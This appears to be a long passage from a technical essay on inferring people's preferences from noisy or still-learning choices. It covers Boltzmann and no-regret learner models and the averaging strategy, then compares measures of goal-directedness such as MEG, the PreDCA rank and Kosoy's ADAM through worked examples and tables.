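Fitting a separate β for each demonstrator is less promising. The specialists are about equally skilled, so their β values would be similar. No positive β makes an action that 19 out of 20 people avoid look like the better one. The demonstrators in the arithmetic task also differ in which tool they know, not in how noisy they are.

When skill does vary, fitting a separate β to each demonstrator can even lead an observer to mistake someone of middling skill for the expert. Suppose again that the portals are 20 separate choices with equal stakes, and that demonstrator k takes the first k portals and walks in the other cases. If all the portals are good, demonstrator 20 is perfect but about half of the others do no better than chance. If only the first ten are good, demonstrator 10 is perfect and nearly everyone else does better than chance. The data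 are about 10¹⁴ times as probable under the second hypothesis, so if all the portals are in fact good, the observer wrongly concludes that demonstrator 10 is the expert. An observer who knows that demonstrator 20 loses nothing avoids this mistake, but one who applies the same loose limit on loss to everyone may not.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's results also suggest that a fitted noise level would not be enough. In one version of Lunar Lander, the simulated demonstrators were precise but wrong about the reward, and the methods had to learn from recordings alone. A standard method reached 99% of the best demonstrator's score. ILEED, an earlier method that estimates each person's precision but not their private errors, reached 85%, and the full method reached 114%. Some of the gap between ILEED and the full method may arise because ILEED also ignores how actions lead to new states. But in their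 grid worlds, the full method's advantage over standard IRL was again greatest when demonstrators were precise but mistaken.

The demonstrators in the portal grid are similarly precise and mistaken. But someone who doesn't know about a portal has a false belief about the map rather than a private goal, so even the full method would have to represent their ignorance as a preference for walking.

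## People who are still learning: what an observer can recover

The demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' grid never discover the portals they don't know about. Real people usually improve with practice, so their early choices may reflect ignorance more than taste. A new user of a film service may try westerns, musicals and documentaries before learning that they like thrillers best. An observer who assumes the user knew their tastes all along will mistake the early experiments for preferences.

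Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. At each step the learner takes an action and sees its reward. The observer sees only the actions and must keep estimating the reward function. The paper is purely theoretical.

### Two models of a learner

In the simplest version, the learner faces the same choice at each of T steps. A no-regret learner has total regret of at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, the learner can lose up to 100 units in 10,000 steps and 1,000 units in a million, so the most it can lose per step on average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The optimality fraction therefore tends to 1, provided the best action beats the baseline. The model doesn't specify which mistakes the learner makes, or when.

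A Boltzmann learner chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts, but using estimated rewards instead of the true ones. The estimates converge to the true rewards, and their errors add up to at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. But β stays fixed, so the learner's choices remain noisy even as the estimates improve. With β = 5 and two options whose rewards differ by 0.1, a fully informed Boltzmann learner still takes the worse option 38% of the time. They lose about 378 units of reward every 10,000 steps, so they are not a no-regret learner.

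Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge the observer by three standards. The weakest is the loss from taking the action that is best under the observer's estimate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and true rewards. The strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action. For each standard, they sum the errors over all T steps, and the observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T.

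| | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible |

The entries are the same for a single repeated choice and for tasks with several states.

### Copying the last action

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. Anyone who follows these estimates repeats the learner's choices one step late, so they lose what the learner lost plus at most one unit for the first guess, which the observer makes before seeing any actions. The total loss is at most 1 + f(T). For f(T) = √T and T = 10,000, the bound is 101 units, or about 0.01 per step.

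With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the bound as |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. With 50 states and the same f and T, this is 150 units. The bound allows one unit for the first guess in each state, which is too little if a wrong guess can lead to a trap. In Kosoy's kind of task, a perfect learner always works and the bound is 2, but an observer whose first guess is the fatal action loses all 10,000 units.

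An observer who copies also learns nothing about the other actions. If they assigned 0 to every genre except thrillers and the film service stops offering thrillers, they can't recommend a second choice.

### Two gaps, one behaviour

No method can recover the missing values from low regret alone. Suppose there are two options. The first is worth 1, and the second is worth either 0.9 or 0.1. A learner who always chooses the first option has no regret and behaves identically in both cases. Whatever value the observer estimates for the second option, it will be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. Over 10,000 steps, the errors add up to at least 4,000, and watching for longer doesn't reduce the average error.

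The same example rules out matching the Boltzmann policy. At β = 5, that policy takes the second option 38% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 1.1% of the time if the gap is 0.9, so no single estimate fits both cases.

The learner in this argument hardly learns anything, but a more realistic learner causes the same problem. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes one who tries options at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then commits to whichever did best. The length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, so the learner explores just as much for a small gap as for a large one.

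### When the observer knows more

The impossibility result applies when the observer knows only that the person is a no-regret learner. An observer who knows which learning rule the person follows can do much better. In 1998, Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine an agent's reward function by watching it during learning instead of afterwards. Guo and colleagues show that this is possible for two standard rules.

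One of these rules is successive elimination. The learner tries the options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls behind the leader's by more than

2 √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried each option. The observer can't see the averages but can see when the learner drops an option, and the gap must then be close to the threshold. For T = 10,000, a learner drops the worse option after about 91 tries if the gap is 0.9. If the gap is 0.1, dropping it would take about 7,400 tries of each option, so the learner is still alternating when the task ends.

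The number of times a learner tries an option limits how precisely an observer can estimate its value. Guo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the average error below about 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of tries. A learner who tries bad options less often therefore reveals less about how bad they are.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case of a poor performer whose choices are very informative. A person who repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best option, but each choice shows whether the previous one won. A robot that sees only these choices, and can act on the person's behalf, can do as well as the best learner who sees the rewards directly.

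In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the gaps in value that a learner who chooses at random believes exist between options. These may differ from the true gaps. One random choice rule is Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the learner's evidence. The observer can work out how uncertain the learner is from the number of tries, and use this to convert the choice probabilities into believed gaps. The conversion becomes unstable as a probability approaches 0 or 1, because a tiny error in the probability then produces a large error in the gap. In simulations with four options, the share of steps usable for the conversion fell towards zero as the learners settled.

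Knowing the structure of the reward can help as much as knowing the learning rule. In an online advertising auction, the profit from every possible bid depends on a single unknown number, the value of a click to the advertiser. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this to infer advertisers' values by assuming that their regret is low. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, an analyst may believe that regret is low without knowing how low, so the method treats regret as a second unknown and keeps every pair of value and regret that fits the bids. Suppose a steady higher bid would have won 100 more clicks for 3,000 more coins. An advertiser who values a click at 40 coins then has a regret of at least 1,000 coins, while one who values it at 30 would have gained nothing from the higher bid.

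Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the approach on 120 people, who bid in groups of five in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. They randomly assigned each person a value per click, then estimated it from the second half of the bids as the value that would minimize the person's regret. The typical error was 23% under one payment rule and 26% under another, similar to or slightly lower than the error of methods that assume the bidders have reached an equilibrium.

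The assumption of low regret fit some people much better than others. Bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much, perhaps because they disliked losing, and this made the method's estimates of their value too high, by an average of 37% for the lowest value under the second payment rule. Since the values were assigned at random, the difference can't come from the bidders' general ability, so a limit on loss that suits one position in a task may be wrong for another.

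### Reading values from errors

A Boltzmann learner keeps taking worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are. The observer can therefore recover the gaps from frequencies alone, without knowing how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their method the averaging strategy. It calculates the share of steps pₜ(a) on which the learner has taken each action so far, and finds the reward that would make a Boltzmann policy produce exactly those shares:

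Rₜ(a) = (1/β) [ ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions ] + σ/|A|.

Here |A| is the number of actions and σ is the sum of their rewards. The observer has to fix σ in advance, because adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change the learner's behaviour.

Suppose β = 5 and a learner takes the worse of two options 3,775 times in 10,000. The estimated gap is ln(6,225/3,775)/5, or 0.10. If the learner takes it only 110 times, the estimate is ln(9,890/110)/5, or 0.90. An observer can therefore easily distinguish the two cases that looked identical for a no-regret learner.

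The estimate can be wrong because of chance, or because the learner's early choices reflected mistaken beliefs. The proof bounds each effect on the frequencies and then converts errors in frequency into errors in reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

(2/β) Σ (1/κₜ) √( 2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1) ) + Σ (1/κₜ) f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

The first sum accounts for chance and the second for the learner's own ignorance. The number κₜ is the probability of the rarest action in the data so far or in the learner's eventual policy, whichever is lower. If f(t) = √t and κₜ doesn't shrink, both sums grow roughly as √T, so the average error tends to zero.

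Dividing by κₜ makes the guarantee weak for large gaps. With β = 5, δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the bound on the error at step 10,000 is about 0.08 for a gap of 0.1 and about 2.8 for a gap of 0.9. The second bound is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The strategy does far better than its guarantee, since chance alone would typically shift the larger estimate by only about 0.02.

Greater skill makes the problem worse. At β = 20, a learner who knows the rewards takes an option that is worse by 0.9 about once in 66 million steps. The strategy uses the logarithm of each action's frequency, so it can't start until the learner has tried every action. The bound doesn't count any errors before then.

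### Known β, one episode and repeated visits

The observer must know β, and β must be the same at every step. A wrong β only rescales the gaps between values, but that still fails the strictest standard, which requires recovering the values themselves.

When there are several states, the observer applies the same strategy in each state to recover the action values Q\*. The bound gives less weight to states the learner rarely visits, and it includes a state only after the learner has tried every action there. It gives no useful guarantee about a state with a fatal action, because a learner who has tried that action can't return.

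Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that all learning happens in one finite episode without discounting (γ = 1), and that each state has a single set of action values. These assumptions are compatible only in some tasks. If a person can earn one unit of reward per step until the task ends, the value of working depends on how many steps are left. Treating each number of remaining steps as a separate state would solve this, but the learner could then visit each state only once. The result suits tasks such as a maze in which every step gives a negative reward and rewards stop at the exit.

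### What remains a conjecture

For a Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave four cases open: matching the best action and matching the Boltzmann policy, each with one state and with several. For a single state, they conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence between the Boltzmann policies to the order of β√(|A|T). They also argue that any such method would find the best action with a total loss of the same order, but their proof shows only that if the total divergence is of order √T, the loss is at most of order T^(3/4). Under this weaker bound, the average loss still goes to zero as T grows.

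For a single state, the open question is narrower than it appears in the table. If every estimated reward is within some distance of the true one, the action that looks best is worse than the true best by at most twice that distance, and the divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and true rewards is at most 2β times the distance. The result for reward values therefore already covers both weaker standards once the learner has tried every action. The conjecture would add a bound that also covers the earlier steps and doesn't become enormous when some action is rare.

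### When errors don't measure value

An observer can infer more from the same choices with the Boltzmann model because it assumes that the frequency of an error indicates how much reward the error loses. If that assumption is wrong, so is the extra inference. With two options and T = 10,000, a learner who explores for T^(2/3) steps and then commits takes the worse option about 232 times, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.9. An observer who applies the averaging strategy with β = 5 will infer a gap of about 0.75 in both cases. With T = 1,000,000, the estimate rises to 1.06, which is more than the largest possible gap, although the rewards haven't changed. An observer who assumes only that the learner has low regret would identify the better option but not the size of the gap.

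Human errors also depend on the value of exploring. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had people play two slot machines four times as instructed, then gave them either one or six free choices. Even when people had seen each machine twice, they were more likely to start with the one that had paid less if they had six choices, because what they learned could improve their later choices. If somebody picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time with one choice left and 30% with six, an observer who assumes a fixed β will conclude that the difference in value between the machines is about 40% smaller in the longer game.

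Wang and Wilson also showed people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. People repeated their choices more often than independent noise would predict. At least 14% of the variability came from a consistent response to what they had seen. Up to 86% may have been random noise, as the Boltzmann model assumes, but the size of that noise changed with the number of choices left.

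An observer can't tell from choices alone which account of the errors is right. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) note that inferring preferences from noisy choices requires an assumption about the noise, and they propose using response times as well. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in value. If the response times meet a simple condition, the observer can work out which option a person prefers without assuming any particular form of noise.

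## Scoring agency itself: goal-directedness and Kosoy's measures

Every model so far assumes that the person is pursuing a goal. Some theorists ask to what degree a system is pursuing a goal at all. An observer needs some answer to this before using IRL on an animal, a company or a computer program. For example, a river reliably reaches the sea, but a reward function for it would explain nothing.

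The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

### Goals as predictions

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal improves our predictions compared with assuming random choice:

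MEG = max over β of the expected value of Σ [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and |A| is the number of available actions. The policy π_β is the maximum-causal-entropy model of an agent pursuing the goal. This model matches the Boltzmann model when no choice affects later ones.

Suppose a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is 0.69, where the model also predicts 80%. The mouse's MEG is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

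As with Anna and Ben, the best β is the one at which the predicted average utility equals the observed average. At β = 0 the model predicts random choice, so every policy scores zero. As β changes, the score changes at a rate equal to the policy's average utility minus the average the model predicts. Two policies with the same average utility in the same task therefore have the same MEG. Anna and Ben both score about 0.61 bits out of a possible 1.58, although the model describes Anna's choices well and Ben's badly.

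Because the observer fits β afresh for each utility function, doubling every utility halves β and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the utility function also leaves the score unchanged. By this measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is therefore as goal-directed towards cheese as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since neither result is likely to be an accident, but note that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice.

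### When the goal is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score any utility function in a chosen class achieves. If the class contains every utility function over the three options Anna and Ben choose from, Anna's score stays at about 0.61 bits, while Ben's rises to 1.34. The utility function that gives Ben this score ranks the worthless option second, which is the same mistake an observer makes when inferring Ben's preferences with the Boltzmann model.

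Clara, who always takes the option worth 9, gets the maximum of 1.58 bits. Any perfectly consistent policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. The observer therefore has to measure goal-directedness towards something other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. An observer can also leave out what the system is optimizing for, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

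*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MEG depends on the observer's choice of variables and utility functions, which supports part of this conclusion. But two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same score, so observers who get different scores can trace the difference to specific choices.

The measure also can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the distant one. This helps with long tasks, because an observer can find evidence of planning without following the consequences for years. However, someone who saves money only to buy a house will score as at least as goal-directed towards the money as towards the house.

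### Noise and easy goals in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal square gives a reward of +10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

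In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but chose at random on a fraction ε of its steps. (This ε is a rate of random actions, not a limit on regret.)

| Random actions, ε | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. Surprisingly, an agent that follows the optimal policy 90% of the time is about ten times as goal-directed towards a utility function produced by the algorithm as towards the true reward. This is probably because known-goal MEG depends only on the average reward, which random steps beside a cliff reduce sharply. The algorithm's utility function doesn't have to penalise those steps so heavily.

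In the other experiment, the agent was always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall up to three squares, but it rises slightly at four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its behaviour better. An observer who took the best-fitting utility function as the agent's real goal would conclude that the agent didn't want the other squares.

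With one goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score, although it should be at least as high if the class of utility functions searched includes the true one. The algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and improves it gradually, so it can stop before finding the best one, and the resulting score is only a lower bound.

Calculating MEG also requires running many policies in the environment, which observers of people usually can't do, and the calculation may be impractical in large tasks. More fundamentally, the score covers only the situations the system reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

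### A rank among random policies

Kosoy, who proved the theorem about learning from a softmax advisor, later proposed an approach to AI alignment called PreDCA. An AI of this kind would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, work out which of them are human, and pursue their goals. To do this, it would need a way to recognise agents and tell what their goals are.

For a given utility function, the PreDCA measure is

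score = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well).

If one random policy in eight does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 3 bits. The measure requires no β and no assumption about how the agent makes errors. Like known-goal MEG, it uses only the utility the agent's policy attains, but it converts that utility into a rank, as an exam percentile does with marks.

Kosoy generates the random policies by running random computer programs, which makes policies with short descriptions more common. In small examples we can use coin flips instead.

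The rank also rules out the explanation that someone who pursues a goal perfectly is failing at the opposite goal. Under the opposite goal, every random policy does at least as well as this person, so the share is 1 and the score is zero. MEG gives both explanations the same score unless the observer adds a sign.

### Ten decisions, one of them large

Suppose three people each make ten yes-or-no decisions. The right answer is worth 91 points in one decision and 1 point in each of the other nine, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Hana gets one of the 1-point decisions wrong, Ivan gets only the 91-point decision wrong, and Julia gets only the 91-point decision right. The baseline in the table is ten wrong answers.

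| | Hana | Julia | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Optimality fraction | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Fitted β, per point | 2.1 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| MEG | 5.5 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Rank among random policies | 6.7 bits | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |

Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, ten do at least as well as Hana's (the perfect set and the nine with one small mistake), and log₂(1,024/10) is about 6.7. The 512 sets with the right answer to the large decision do at least as well as Julia's. For Ivan, the count is 513, because only his own set is added to those 512.

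Julia collects ten times as many points as Ivan but ranks immediately above him, because no set of answers is worth between 9 and 91 points. The optimality fraction directly measures the size of this gap, which the ranking does not reflect. But it barely separates Julia from Hana, because the nine small decisions together are worth only 9% of the total.

The fitted β describes Hana very well. It implies that she always gets the large decision right and misses one small decision in nine. For Ivan, β is slightly negative, which implies that he prefers wrong answers. The model predicts that he gets about 49% of the small decisions right, but he actually gets all nine right. His mistake on the large decision outweighs them because the fit depends only on the total.

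A simple count of right answers has the reverse problem and gives Hana and Ivan the same score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this kind of count for language models that navigate grids, measuring the share of an agent's actions that are optimal. This share falls steadily as distance from the goal increases, up to about 20 steps. The measure shows where the agents make mistakes, but not how much each mistake hurts their performance.

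Suppose each person goes through ten rounds of the same decisions and makes the same mistakes every time. The optimality fractions and β values don't change, but the other scores do.

| After 100 decisions | Hana | Julia | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 55 bits | 7.1 bits | 7.1 bits |
| Rank among random policies | 57 bits | 10 bits | 0.001 bits |

Hana's rank rises because very few random policies can match her in every round. Ivan's falls almost to zero because he has 90 points after ten rounds, and a random policy beats him if it gets at least one large decision right, which has a probability of 1,023/1,024. His score of 1 bit in the single round came from the small number of decisions and was weak evidence of his ability.

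For people who do better than random, MEG and the rank are closely related. If the task itself involves no chance, and the random policies come from coin flips, the share of them with utility U of at least u satisfies

share ≤ (average of exp(βU) over random policies) / exp(βu)

for any positive β, by Markov's inequality. At the best-fitting β, the right-hand side equals exp(−MEG). The rank is therefore never lower than MEG when we measure both in the same units, and over many repeated rounds they grow at about the same rate.

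This growth makes sense if the scores measure evidence, because a hundred good decisions are much harder to explain as luck than ten. But it makes the scores misleading as measures of competence across tasks of different lengths. Someone who gets 60% of 1,000 equally important decisions right has a MEG of about 29 bits, while someone who gets ten out of ten right has a MEG of 10 bits.

In a long task with a trap, a person can even rank high while getting a very low share of the utility. One example is the 100-step task in which a person can work or make a fatal move at each step. Somebody who works for seven steps and then makes the fatal move collects 7% of the available reward. Only one random policy in 128 lasts that long, so this person scores 7 bits, more than Hana scores for her first ten decisions.

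Some measures called goal-directedness are fractions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent 0 for random performance and 1 for the best performance its capabilities allow. A language model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 without building the tallest possible tower. This separates lack of effort from lack of skill, provided the experimenters have measured the agent's skills correctly. A score above 1 would mean they had underestimated those skills.

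### ADAM: how complex must a policy be to do as well?

The PreDCA measure needs a utility function, and an observer who can choose any function can always find one that makes a policy look perfect, such as one that rewards exactly what the policy does. Any test of whether a system has goals must exclude such contrived functions. Otherwise a rock would pass, because it scores perfectly on a function that rewards lying still.

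Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, excludes them with a measure called ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that attains at least as much expected utility as π. U is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior beliefs about the world by making simpler hypotheses more probable. The formula asks how complex a policy must be to do as well as π, then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs.

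Suppose a policy consists of 1,000 yes-or-no responses with no pattern, so that describing it takes about 1,000 bits. A goal that rewards exactly those responses also takes about 1,000 bits to describe. No simpler policy achieves this goal, so the score is about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. But if some goal takes only 300 bits to describe, including the prior, and no policy simpler than 1,000 bits does as well at it, the score is at least 700.

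Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. For a computable policy, the score can't exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant. Changing the programming language used to measure complexity also changes the score by at most a constant. This second constant matters little for a policy that takes millions of bits to describe, but it could easily exceed the score itself in a task with ten decisions.

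ADAM can be infinite, as it is for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises expected utility. No computer program can do this exactly, so no policy with a finite description does as well. Kosoy contrasts ADAM with an earlier measure by Hutter and Shane Legg, which scores a policy by its expected utility across all computable environments. The earlier measure also gives AIXI the highest score, but it requires a goal to be given from the start.

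Kosoy also considers a version that replaces the minimum complexity with the PreDCA rank. The two are related because a random program produces a policy of complexity k with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. If the simplest policy that does as well as π has complexity k, the share of random policies that do as well is at least about 2⁻ᵏ, so the rank is at most about k bits. ADAM is therefore never much lower than the rank-based version. Whether they always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

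### Short programs with long searches

ADAM's weakness is that a very simple program can be a very good agent if it has unlimited time. The rules of chess are short, and a program that searches every possible game and picks the best move is only slightly longer, so subtracting the complexity of the goal leaves almost nothing. A grandmaster who pursues this goal scores no higher, because the same short program does at least as well. The ten decisions have the same problem, since anybody can read the right answers off the list of points.

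A commenter on the article made a similar argument about programs that approximate AIXI. Such a program needs a number that sets how long it searches, and a few symbols can specify an enormous number. So the program could pursue its goal extremely well and still have a low score. Kosoy agreed and described ADAM without limits on computing as only a toy model.

A more realistic version would also count the computing resources a program uses. Kosoy had sketched one earlier, a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithms of its running time and preparation time, and the memory it uses at each stage. Because of the logarithm, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the sum as n bits of program length. On a common estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, the time for an exhaustive search would add about 400 bits to the simple program's total, and a grandmaster could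 receive credit for playing well without such a search.

Neither version gives an observer a practical test. Kolmogorov complexity and the expected utility of a policy under AIXI's prior are both uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate them for every input. Penalizing programs for the computation they use addresses the problem of unrealistic search programs, but calculating the score would still require searching over goals and policies.

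Most random strings have high complexity, so a program that flips coins can easily produce complex policies. Kosoy conjectures that it can't easily produce agents, because the average ADAM score of its policies can't be much higher than the program's complexity. If this is true, a high score is unlikely to arise by chance.

### From a score to a goal

To infer what an agent wants, Kosoy fixes the prior and looks for the utility functions with the highest or nearly highest score. A good candidate is a simple goal that only complex policies could pursue as well as the agent does. In the example with 1,000 responses, the 300-bit goal beats the contrived one by at least 700 bits.

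Kosoy presents this as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't infer goals from behaviour alone. The answer works against their most extreme alternatives, such as the contrived goal and the opposite goal, but it doesn't show that only one goal will remain. Kosoy originally conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, the functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and an added constant. A commenter asked whether a Go program would play any differently if a strange position it never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", because one can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes. Other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

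Later notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mark the conjecture as false but keep ADAM's tentative 2023 definition. PreDCA was renamed Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. It relies on a theory of which computations the universe is running, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* revises that theory.

Superimitation means observing somebody's policy and pursuing the same goals much more successfully. Kosoy points out a difficulty with using ADAM for this. An observer could presumably infer the goal exactly only as the person's score approached infinity, but such a person would already be acting optimally and need no help. With a finite score, the observer's mistakes about the goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage that the person lacks, such as faster hardware, so that it could improve on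 even a perfect policy.
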